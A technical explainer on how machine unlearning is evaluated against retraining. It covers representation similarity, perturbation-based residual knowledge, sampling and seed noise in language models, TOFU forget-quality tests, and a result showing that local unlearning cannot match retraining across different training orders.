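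Comparing features number by number doesn't work for networks trained with different seeds, because they can store the same information in different units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each network arranges a set of images relative to one another:

1. Run the same images through both networks, record the features, and subtract each feature's average over the images.
2. For each network, multiply the features of every pair of images together and add up the products. This gives a table with one entry per pair.
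3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists are proportional.

If X and Y hold the two networks' features, with one row per image, the formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

Suppose a network describes four images with a single feature, which takes the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. A second network with the values −2, −2, 2 and 2 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it groups the images in the same way. The values 3, 1, −1 and −3 would give a CKA of 0.8 with the first network, and the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 would give a CKA of 0.

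Yong and colleagues applied CKA to ResNet-18 networks after deleting a class from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks without that class as a reference population, which took about an hour on one GPU, and held out another retrained network as a control. They also froze each network and trained a new last layer on all ten classes, to see how well its features could still be used to recognize the deleted class.

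| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set CKA with the retrained models | Forget-set accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
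| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 0.630 | 70.2% |

SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to imitate it on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. The resulting model has almost the same accuracy as a retrained one, but its forget-set CKA is 0.517, below the control's 0.800 and even the original model's 0.580.

The team resampled the ten reference models 10,000 times to check whether the choice of retrained models could produce a gap of this size. Each time, they recalculated the range of scores between pairs of retrained models and checked whether each tested model's score fell outside it. They counted a difference as detected if the score fell outside the range in at least 95% of resamples. SCRUB's forget-set CKA did so in every resample, and the control's did so in 0.09% of them.

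The team repeated this test with five other measures, including CKA on the retain set and the direction in which the average features had moved from those of the original model. The control passed five of the six tests and was inconclusive on the other. Every unlearning method failed all six, except POUR-P, which was inconclusive on two.

All the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. This probably made the retrained networks more alike than networks trained from random weights, so the range may be unusually narrow. The team also found low CKA scores on larger datasets, but compared against only one retrained model there. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, SCRUB still labeled 68% of the deleted class correctly, so an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the failure.

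The CIFAR-10 results don't show that SCRUB's outputs matched the retrained model's. Both models had 0% accuracy on the deleted images, so neither gave them their true label, but the study doesn't report how often their wrong labels differed. The membership inference attack, which uses only outputs, scored 40.2% on SCRUB and 26.3% on the control. A careful comparison of outputs might therefore reveal part of the hidden difference.

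The two internal tests also rank the methods differently. With a new last layer, SCRUB is within a percentage point of retraining and POUR-P is the furthest from it. By CKA, POUR-P is closer to retraining than SCRUB is. CKA compares the whole arrangement of the deleted images, while a new last layer needs only enough information to separate them from the other classes. A report that a model "differs internally" should therefore say which measure was used.

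Jeon and colleagues propose the Information Difference Index, which is closer to the new-last-layer test. It estimates the mutual information between a network's features and a yes-or-no label for whether an image belongs to the forget set. If half the images belong to it, the mutual information ranges from 0 bits, when the features are unrelated to the label, to 1 bit, when they fully determine it. The index covers several layers and uses a retrained model as the reference instead of zero information, because a network that never trained on airplanes can still produce distinctive features for them.

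### Paired seeds in RULER

CKA allows for different seeds, whereas *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) removes seed noise. It trains the original and retrained models from the same starting weights and uses the whole training set at every step, so data order can't vary. The unlearned model starts from the original, so it shares this history too.

This design allows a direct comparison of features. Suppose one network represents a record as (1, 0) and another represents it as (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these features is 0, even if the networks differ only in the order of their units. Shared starting weights largely prevent such reordering, so the remaining differences should come from the deleted data and the unlearning procedure.

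RULER's main score is the average cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' features on the forget set, minus the median similarity on the retain set. A negative score means the two models differ more on deleted records than on a typical retained one. Cosma and Finke tested small networks on ten tabular datasets, with ten seeds each. Four unlearning methods, each tested on three forget set sizes, passed a membership inference check on average. All 12 scores were negative and 10 were statistically significant, but they were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

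The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of significant results, because the score subtracts a median from a mean. Suppose five records have cosines of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.94. Their median is 0.99 and their mean is 0.98, so identical forget and retain sets with these cosines would score −0.01 rather than 0. Cosma and Finke report that the retain-set cosines have a similar lower tail. All 12 scores were significant in a simpler test, but replacing the median with a mean left only 3 significant and reversed the sign of 5.

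They also compared independently retrained models with each other and found scores centered near zero. That doesn't settle the question, because the independently retrained models had different starting weights and so lacked the paired models' very close alignment.

Pairing also works only under restricted training conditions. With batches of 128 records, the score turned positive for three of the four methods. Deleting records changes which records are in each batch, so the original and retrained models no longer share the same training randomness. This fits the earlier finding that training amplifies tiny changes. Pairing also tests something narrower than retraining equivalence, because it compares each unlearned model only with the retrained model that shares its seed.

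RULER includes a second score that needs no retrained model. It finds the most similar retained record for each deleted one and ranks that similarity among the same values for retained records. A rank of 0.50 is typical. In a network trained to classify gender from face photographs, deleting all the images of selected people gave ranks of 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no unlearning method brought the rank to 0.50. But on the tabular data, retrained models had similar ranks to the unlearned models, so a departure from 0.50 may reflect the data rather than failed unlearning.

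### Disagreement near forgotten images

Differences can also appear in the outputs when the inputs change slightly. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made many slightly altered copies of each forget image and ran them through an unlearned and a retrained model. They define

residual knowledge = (share of copies the unlearned model labels correctly) / (share the retrained model labels correctly)

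If the unlearned model is right on 90 of 100 copies and the retrained model on 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests the unlearned model still recognizes the neighborhood of an image it should have forgotten. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove the models agree, since they may be right on different copies.

On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues found residual knowledge for over 7% of forget images at a perturbation of about 0.03, or roughly 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The forget set was half the training images of one class. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio about as high as in the original model. In a smaller five-class experiment, a method based on a linear approximation of the network came close to the retrained model's error rate on the unaltered forget images (7.0% versus 8.3%), but its ratio on perturbed images stayed above 1.

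The study doesn't measure the ratio between two retrained models. Like ToW, it compares the retrained model with itself, so retraining scores exactly 1. Suppose two retrained models label 90 and 60 of the copies correctly. The ratio is 1.5 in one direction and 0.67 in the other, and the average is 1.08. Any such difference pushes the average above 1, so different random seeds alone would produce some apparent residual knowledge. The unlearned and retrained models may also have labeled some of the affected images differently before the perturbation, because the retrained model mislabeled 9.5% of the unaltered forget images.

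Hsu and colleagues argue that some local disagreement is unavoidable because of high-dimensional geometry. Their argument treats every possible input as a point on a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the boundary of any region that covers half of it. If two models disagree on at least half the surface, a small step from almost any point can reach an input on which they disagree. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images (3,072 numbers), the paper's formula implies that at least 84% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 is within 0.03 of any region that covers half of it.

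The argument assumes that the models disagree on half of all possible inputs. Most of those inputs look like random noise, and two models could agree on nearly every real photograph while disagreeing on much of the noise. The result also concerns typical points on the sphere, so it doesn't prove that a disagreement lies near any particular photograph. Two retrained models that met the assumption would also disagree near almost every point, so a nearby disagreement alone is not evidence that information about the forget set remains.

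Exact unlearning gives the unlearned and retrained models the same distribution, but the individual models can still differ, so the seed baseline would remain. The paper's probability bound falls to zero in this case, on the assumption that the two models would be identical.

The team also proposes a remedy, RURK, which aims to bring the ratio down to 1 or below by fine-tuning on the retain set while increasing the error on noisy copies of the forget images. Suppressing residual knowledge can make a model err more on the forget images than retraining would. On CIFAR-10, the RURK model's error rate on the unaltered forget images was 14.6%, about 5 points higher than the retrained model's.

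### When a hidden difference changes behavior

If unlearning aims for equal behavior in use, a difference in features doesn't matter by itself. Two loan models with the same outputs on every input make the same decision about every applicant. By this standard, a low CKA is not a failure unless it later leads to different outputs. RULER's scores don't show a failure by this standard either, and Cosma and Finke acknowledge that the scores show no exploitable risk for a classifier that outsiders can only query.

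Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough in that situation, but point out that many developers release their models' weights. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can expose information that the model's outputs did not reveal. The team tested this by fine-tuning models on five images from the deleted class and counting the epochs until a model recognized at least 90% of that class's test images.

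| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36%–58% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79%–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77%–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | none recovered |

Selective synaptic dampening meets the behavioral standard. All three of its runs recovered sooner than any retrained model and stayed more accurate on the other classes. If the runs were independent and no different from retraining, the chance of all three recovering before all ten retrained models would be 1 in 286. The POUR-D results are similar, but one of its three runs never recovered.

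SCRUB's fast recovery doesn't meet the standard because its accuracy on every other class was 0%. A model that labeled every input as the deleted class would also score 0% on the others, and it wouldn't need to remember what the deleted class looks like. Amnesiac had a far lower CKA than the other methods in this test but never recovered, so CKA distance from retraining didn't predict how quickly a model relearned.

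Jeon and colleagues froze several unlearned networks and trained new last layers on a random 2% of the training data, or about 1,000 images, of which roughly 100 would come from the deleted class. Some of the unlearned networks then recognized over 82% of that class's test images, while the retrained network reached at most 41%. A company that reused one of these unlearned networks for a new task could benefit from the deleted data in a way that retraining would have prevented. Doing so would require more access to the network than submitting images and reading the labels.

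Residual knowledge meets the standard more directly, because it appears in the model's answers without further training. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a person withdraws from a payment system that uses face or palm recognition, but the system still accepts a slightly altered image of them. Their experiments used ordinary image datasets, so they don't show how often this would happen. They also don't show how much of the measured difference comes from incomplete unlearning. Finding that out would require running the same altered images through a second retrained model.

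## Language models: separating sampling noise and seed noise from the effect of unlearning

A language model usually writes its answer by randomly sampling one word or word fragment at a time according to their probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, whereas an image classifier gives the same image the same label every time. A disagreement between an unlearned and a retrained language model can therefore come from the random sampling, the training seeds or the unlearning.

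### What counts as a different answer

To use the disagreement rate on a language model, researchers must decide what counts as the model's label. On a multiple-choice question, the label can be the option with the highest probability, as it would be for a classifier, so no random draw is involved. On an open question, it can be a sampled answer, but researchers then need a rule for when two answers are the same, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" differ only in wording. The label can also be a grader's mark of right or wrong, although two different wrong answers then count as agreement.

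The scoring method can change the conclusion about a model. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for a prefix that would bring back unlearned knowledge. The prefix restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they took the most probable answer letter as the response, but helped very little when they scored the text of the answers instead.

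### When one model disagrees with itself

Two answers sampled from one model can differ as often as the labels of two separate runs, as in the earlier example with 80–20 odds. Answers sampled from two models trained with different seeds would therefore sometimes differ even if the seed had no effect on the models' probabilities.

Sampling the same model twice provides a control. Let p_k be the probability that a trained model gives answer k, which may vary from seed to seed. Then

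disagreement between seeds − average disagreement of a model with itself = Σ_k (variance of p_k across seeds)

Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that answers "A" 90% of the time, the other half produce one that does so 70% of the time, and all other answers are "B". Two answers sampled from the same model differ 18% of the time for the first kind and 42% for the second, an average of 30%. Answers from two models with different seeds differ 32% of the time on average, so only 2 of those 32 percentage points come from the seed and the rest come from sampling.

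In an unlearning test, the disagreement between two models retrained with different seeds is a baseline that includes both seed noise and sampling noise, as long as researchers sample their answers the same way as the unlearned model's. Sampling one retrained model twice shows how much of that baseline is sampling noise, which researchers can reduce by taking more samples per question.

### How much of the seed effect is sampling noise

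In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this for labels that mark mathematics problems as hard. Developers use such labels to choose problems for a model to practice on. The study concerns learning rather than deletion, but any test that turns sampled answers into labels has the same difficulty.

The team trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with five seeds on 1,023 problems. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of sampled attempts, which means three or fewer out of 32. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 10%, the problem is labeled hard in about 60% of evaluations, so two evaluations of the same model give it different labels 48% of the time. At a true success rate of 30%, it is labeled hard less than 1% of the time. Most of the noise therefore comes from problems near the cutoff.

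The team compared two sets of hard problems using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 problems that share 89 have a similarity of 89/111, or 0.80. The table gives 1 minus the similarity.

| Attempts per problem | Same model, evaluated twice | Models with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.202 | 0.249 | 81% |
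| 128 | 0.123 | 0.166 | 74% |

With 32 attempts, evaluating the same model twice produces about 81% as much disagreement as comparing models trained with different seeds. Someone who compared only models with different seeds could easily attribute all of the disagreement to training.

The fall from 81% to 74% doesn't show how the ratio changes with more attempts, because the seed figure for 32 attempts is an average over ten pairs of models, while the figure for 128 attempts comes from a single pair. Chakma and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly.

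Jaccard similarity ignores problems that neither evaluation marks as hard, so these figures also aren't disagreement rates. One evaluation with 128 attempts marked 292 of the 1,023 problems as hard. If every evaluation marks about that many, a similarity of 0.877 means that 38 problems change label, a disagreement rate of 3.7%. Between seeds, 53 problems would change label, a rate of 5.2%.

More attempts per problem make the labels more stable, but slowly. The team's model of the sampling noise predicts a similarity of 0.63 with 8 attempts and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 attempts, and 0.90 takes a projected 242. The team fixed its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before running those evaluations, and both results fell within the predicted intervals.

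Results also depend on how researchers combine noisy labels. From the same 292 candidates, one rule for combining the five training runs selected 74 problems and another selected 228. Similarly, if an unlearning study counts a question as forgotten only when every run fails it, adding runs would shrink the set of forgotten questions even if the models stayed the same.

### Comparing probabilities in DecisionUnlearn-Bench

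Researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading a model's probabilities directly. Wu and Lim (2026) did this in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Their main dataset, BANKING77, contains customers' messages to a bank, each labelled as one of 77 kinds of request, such as a question about how long a transfer takes.

The experiment used deletions of three sizes. The smallest removed a random 5% of the training messages, the next removed ten clusters of similar messages within larger classes, and the largest removed every message in four classes. The retrained model for each deletion was the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the remaining messages.

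The deleted classes stayed on the list of options, so the retrained model could still choose them by matching a message to the option's name. It correctly classified 21% to 32% of the deleted messages across four combinations of seed and deleted classes. When Wu and Lim replaced the names with meaningless codes, its accuracy on those messages fell to zero. With ordinary names, an unlearned model that never chooses a deleted class has therefore overshot the retrained model.

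The benchmark measures the difference between two models' probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the divergence used in KLoM, computed here with base-2 logarithms. The distance is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and 1 when they put all their probability on different options. If one model splits its probability 80–20 between two options and the other splits it 60–40, the distance is 0.035, although both choose the same option. The label does change in the earlier near-tie between "fox" and "dog", but the distance there is only 0.0003.

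Across 20 models, the median distance between the original and retrained models on the deleted messages was 0.035 for the random 5%, 0.150 for the clusters and 0.477 for whole classes.

To find the noise floor, Wu and Lim trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the full data with three seeds. The original model and the one retrained without the random 5% were 0.030 apart, no more than about twice the distance between versions that differed only in seed. In a pilot with default settings, four of five unlearning methods moved the model further from the retrained one, as measured on these messages, and the fifth had almost no effect.

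This noise floor may be too low for whole-class deletions, because it comes from models trained on every class. Retrained models were not trained on the deleted classes, so their predictions on those classes may vary more from seed to seed.

The next table covers the deletion of four classes from Qwen3.5-0.8B. The original model was 0.608 from the retrained one. GradAscent is the gradient ascent described earlier. GradDiff adds training on the retained messages, and GradDiff-KL adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on those messages. NPO replaces gradient ascent with a more stable objective that treats the deleted answers as unwanted, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. Uniformization is a control meant to erase the model's preferences among the options.

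| Method | Reduction in distance, one run | Share of the 0.608 removed | Pooled reduction, nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.359 | 59% | 0.337 |
| GradAscent | 0.332 | 55% | 0.114 |
| GradDiff | 0.274 | 45% | 0.187 |
| NPO | 0.236 | 39% | 0.168 |
| GradDiff-KL | 0.188 | 31% | not tested |
| Uniformization | 0.160 | 26% | not tested |

In the single run, all six methods came closer to retraining than doing nothing did. But GradDiff-KL and Uniformization exceeded the benchmark's limits on damage to the retained classes, where accuracy may fall by at most 2 percentage points and calibration error may rise by at most 0.02.

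The nine runs combined three seeds with three sets of deleted classes. Only SimNPO came closer to retraining and stayed within the limits in all nine. GradAscent's effect ranged from reducing the distance to retraining by 0.332 to increasing it by 0.341. SimNPO still left a distance of 0.249 in the single run, about eight times the distance for the random 5% deletion.

SimNPO was less reliable elsewhere. With the first seed, it met the benchmark's criterion on 19 of the 20 models. When Wu and Lim repeated the test with a second seed on four of the larger models, the share of the distance removed fell from 55% to 17% on Apertus-8B and from 28% to −18% on Qwen3-4B. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 kinds of request, the average reduction across 48 deleted classes was 0.022. Its 95% interval ran from −0.045 to 0.090, which includes zero, so the result doesn't establish any improvement over the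 original model.

The distance to the retrained model depends both on how much probability unlearning removes from the deleted options and on which other options receive it. In a separate comparison, SimNPO removed 78% as much of that probability as retraining did, and RMU, a method that alters a model's internal features, removed 72% as much. SimNPO covered 56% of the distance to the retrained model, but RMU covered only 4%.

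### TOFU's forget-quality test

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used unlearning test for open-ended answers. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A model is trained on all 200 authors and must then unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, while the retrained model is trained only on the others. None of the four methods tested in the paper unlearned effectively.

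For each question about a forgotten author, the test calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrase of the right answer)

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A model that has no information about the author should give the right and wrong answers about the same probability, for a ratio near 1.

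The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. For every cutoff, it calculates the share of each model's ratios at or below the cutoff, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines forget quality as this p-value, so a perfect score is 1, while other studies use its base-10 logarithm, so a perfect score is 0.

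A low p-value is evidence of a difference, but a high one may only mean that the test had too few questions. Suppose the largest gap is 20 percentage points. With the 40 questions about two forgotten authors, the p-value is about 0.40, which looks like a pass. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. With 40 questions, the gap has to reach about 33 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05.

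Differences between high p-values also mean little. Even if two sets of ratios come from the same distribution, the p-value falls below 0.5 about half the time, so a method that scores 0.9 hasn't necessarily matched retraining better than one that scores 0.5. The scores also vary with the training seed.

The test can return a p-value of 1 when the models differ on every question, because it compares the two distributions of ratios without matching them by question. For example, if the retrained model has ratios of 0.5 and 2 on two questions and the unlearned model has 2 and 0.5, the distributions are identical.

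The result also depends on the wording of the right answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model still repeated answers it was meant to forget word for word, although forget quality had apparently improved a lot, from −20.73 to −5.03 on the logarithmic scale. The second score is still a p-value of only about 0.00001. When the team scored the original answers instead of paraphrases, forget quality fell to −31.05. That figure can't be right if there were 40 questions per model, because the lowest possible score would be about −22.7, but the repeated answers are enough to show that the unlearning failed.

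Cho and colleagues propose FADE, a measure that compares two models without needing a chosen answer. It draws 100 answers per question from each model and calculates the ratio of each answer's probability under the model that produced it to its probability under the other model. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios for each model's answers and adds the two averages. The sum is zero when the models assign the same probabilities. The team also measured the FADE value that training randomness alone produces. On TOFU, many methods that improved forget quality ended up further from the retrained model than the original model was.

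### How closeness to retraining can reward leftover knowledge

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied the problem of wording on a larger scale. They used nine small language models with five seeds each, and taught each of the 45 combinations four invented facts to forget later and four to keep, using several phrasings of each fact. Their matched retraining reference had the same training without the four facts to forget. They then produced 820 unlearned models with different methods and settings.

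Such models are commonly judged by comparing their probabilities with the reference model's on the prompts used in training. Yang and Yeung also tested paraphrases that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning. On these, models that passed the usual comparison still favored the forgotten answers. The average negative log-probability of those answers was 2.82 lower than for facts the models had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

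This can happen because many unlearning methods train on particular sentences. Suppose a model learned where an invented person lives from the sentence "Zorin lives in Velta." Unlearning can make "Velta" unlikely after "Zorin lives in" without changing the answer to "Where is Zorin's house?" If only the first prompt is used for the comparison, the model closely matches the reference, even though it still answers the second prompt with "Velta."

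Such a model can even score better on the usual comparison, because the comparison also covers the facts to keep. Methods that adjusted the model's outputs on particular phrasings often left the knowledge in place, and paraphrased prompts revealed it in 77% to 87% of the resulting models. Methods that edited the weights more directly made models forget across phrasings but damaged their knowledge of the facts to keep, which probably moved them further from the reference on the training prompts.

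In 15 of the 45 combinations, the researchers could compare the model that looked best on the training prompts with one chosen partly by its results on paraphrases.

| How the model was chosen | Distance from the reference on training prompts | Distance on paraphrases of forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Closest on training prompts | 1.55 | 5.17 |
| Chosen partly on paraphrases | 3.56 | 0.80 |

Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the 0.80 is partly a result of how they chose the model. The 5.17 doesn't have this problem, because the usual comparison didn't use the paraphrases.

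They also retrained the reference three times for one combination in each of the five model families. For a typical fact, the largest difference in score between these references was 0.82 to 2.92, depending on the family, with a median of 0.93. A distance of 5.17 is well above this variation between retraining runs.

Their test for leftover knowledge shows again that passing a test doesn't prove equality. It checks whether a model scores better on the forgotten facts than on facts it was never trained on. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70, or 0.014. But after the correction for testing up to 20 models per combination, rejecting any of them required a p-value of 0.0025. All 820 models therefore passed, and would have passed however much of the forgotten facts they retained.

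Using 16 never-learned facts raised the number of possible divisions to 4,845, and the test then rejected 498 models. The researchers ran an equivalence test on the 322 that passed, which requires evidence that a difference is smaller than a stated tolerance. With the tolerance set to the median retraining noise of 0.93, 28% of the 322 models qualified as equivalent to never having learned the facts.

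Never-learned facts can replace a retrained model only if the retained data don't help with the forgotten answers. In TOFU, the retained data do help. Feng and colleagues found that training a model on some TOFU questions improved its accuracy on questions about different authors. In Yang and Yeung's TOFU experiment, the retrained model had error scores of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers and about 8 on new questions. Their test rejected every unlearned model in that experiment because even a model that matched retraining would have appeared to retain too much of the forgotten data.

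## Language models trained in different orders: when one unlearning rule cannot match retraining

Developers usually train a language model in stages, perhaps on following instructions, then on mathematics, then on refusing dangerous requests. Two models can therefore learn the same data in different orders. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 Princeton Language and Intelligence study by Yu, He, Goyal and Arora, argues that a common kind of unlearning cannot make both models match retraining.

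The study concerns local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local methods. Their running time depends on the size of the forget set, not the full training data, so they are practical for large models. They do not account for the order in which a model learned its data.

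### How two models drift apart

Yu and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the mean squared difference between their predictions on test inputs, the measure used earlier for models that predict numbers.

The theorem covers linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Training has two stages, A and B. Each stage fits its own data, with a penalty for moving the weights far from where the previous stage left them. If the data are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the two orders of training give different weights with probability 1.

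Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the model's errors on the forget examples. The labels of those examples are the same for both models, so subtracting one update from the other cancels them and leaves

difference after t steps = (I + M)^t × starting difference

Here I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the step size and the forget inputs. Each step multiplies the difference between the models by a number greater than 1 along the directions of the forget inputs and leaves it unchanged at right angles to them. According to the theorem, the distance between the two models' predictions grows at least exponentially after some initial number of steps.

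If two models each have a single weight, and a difference of 0.1 between those weights grows by 10% a step, the difference reaches 0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 11.7, after 50 steps. If both models should match the same retrained model, at least one of them must then be off by at least half the gap, or about 5.9.

A model with one weight, which it outputs as its prediction, illustrates where the 0.1 could come from. The weight starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway to that stage's label, which is 1 for A and 0.6 for B. Training on A and then B gives 0.55, and the reverse order gives 0.65. Retraining without A gives 0.3 in both cases. Gradient ascent on A starts from the trained weight and increases its distance from 1 by 10% a step.

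| Steps of gradient ascent | A learned first | A learned last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.436 | 0.161 |
| 7 | 0.123 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| 50 | −51.8 | −40.1 | 11.7 |

The model that learned A first is closest to the target of 0.3 after five steps, and the other is closest after seven. A developer who doesn't know the training order can't tell whether to use five steps or seven.

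### What the theorem adds to known failures

The last row of the table would count as a failure even without a second model, because gradient ascent has driven both weights far from 0.3. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, had already described this collapse in language models, where gradient ascent briefly improved forget quality and then ruined it along with the model's other abilities. So the exponential growth in the theorem is less informative than the difference in the early steps, when unlearning might still succeed.

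A developer could choose the number of steps separately for each model, for example by stopping when the loss on the forget set reaches a target level. In the one-weight example, this works if the developer knows the retrained model's loss on that set.

With more weights, gradient ascent can fail to match retraining no matter when it stops. In linear regression, gradients from the forget set change the weights only along the directions of the forget inputs. Suppose the forgotten example has a value of zero for the second of two features, and the two training orders leave the second weight at 0.5 and 0.6. Gradient ascent on that example changes neither value. If retraining would give both models the same second weight, at least one model's second weight stays wrong by 0.05 or more.

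*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent can unlearn a training example in linear predictors and small networks, under certain assumptions about the data and the trained model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns one unlearning rule applied to models with different training histories.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares gradient ascent with retraining in linear regression. It finds that the extra squared error on a test input is proportional to the square of that input's inner product with the forgotten example, apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. The extra error is therefore concentrated on inputs that resemble the forgotten example.

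### Four positions for the safety stage

To test whether order matters in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights). Each went through four stages:

- **Instructions:** 4,000 instruction–response pairs
- **Invented authors:** 4,000 questions and answers from TOFU
- **Mathematics:** 8,000 worked solutions to school problems from the GSM8K dataset
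- **Safety:** 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

The safety stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages always came in the same order. This gave 20 fine-tuned models. The team then tried to unlearn the safety data from each model using gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO separately, which produced 60 unlearned models. They chose safety data to study the effect of training order and did not release the less safe models.

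The forget score is the fall in the average log-likelihood of a refusal, measured over the original wording and 20 similar phrases. The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after gradient ascent. The last column converts each score into a typical fall in probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Position of the safety stage | Forget score | Probability divided by about |
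|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 3,000,000 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1,300 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3,600 |
| Last | 2.9 | 18 |

The same procedure therefore had very different effects on models that had learned the same four datasets. Its side effects also varied, and in the two largest models the loss of accuracy on GSM8K problems differed by as much as 20% between training orders. The team averaged five attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise.

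### Why recently learned data are harder to unlearn

In every combination of model and method but one, unlearning was slowest when the safety stage came last, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. The exception was SimNPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the model that learned the safety data last still had a below-average forget score.

The one-weight example shows two possible reasons. Stage A contributes 0.5 to the final weight if it comes last but 0.25 if it comes first, because stage B then halves its contribution. The model that learned A last therefore has more to undo. It also has a smaller error on A, so its first gradient ascent steps are smaller.

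*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general version of this fading for training with the same kind of penalty. When the loss is bowl-shaped near the current weights, the paper's upper bound on an old stage's remaining influence shrinks exponentially with the number of retained stages that follow it. Later training therefore removes some of the old stage's influence before unlearning begins.

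The cause in language models is not yet known. One hypothesis is that a model fits the forget set unusually well when it trains on that set in the last stage, because the step size falls toward the end. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which unlearning starts near a minimum of the loss and its updates may never escape it. But the model's confidence before unlearning can't be the whole explanation. In the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, two versions with nearly identical starting predictions on both the forgotten and the retained prompts still diverged during unlearning.

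Slower forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, but not always. At a high learning rate, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned the safety data last was both the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

The effect of timing also depends on whether the model sees the data more than once. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), mixing a small part of the later training data into pretraining helped the abilities gained from the later training survive further fine-tuning. Knowing only when a model last saw some data may therefore not be enough to predict how easily it will lose what it learned from that data.

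### Whether the four models share one retrained target

The four models all have the same retrained target, which the argument from these experiments depends on. Removing the safety stage leaves the same three datasets in the same order, wherever that stage had been. The optimizer and learning-rate schedule restart at every stage, so removing one stage doesn't change the settings of the others. Retraining would therefore give the same distribution of models in all four cases, although individual models would still differ by seed.

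The theorem reverses the order of two whole stages, A and B, so whether both orders have the same retraining target depends on the forget set. If the forget set is exactly stage A, only B remains and the target is the same. If the forget set is only part of A, the remaining data still come in two different orders, and the two retrained models can differ. Two unlearned models could then be far apart because each correctly matched its own target. This could explain a modest difference after a few steps, but not unlimited divergence, since the distance between the two retrained models is fixed.

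The experiments compare unlearned models with each other, not with retrained ones. They can show that several models don't all match the target, but not which comes closest. Yu and colleagues also write that often none of the models can match retraining, but establishing that would require a comparison with retrained models.

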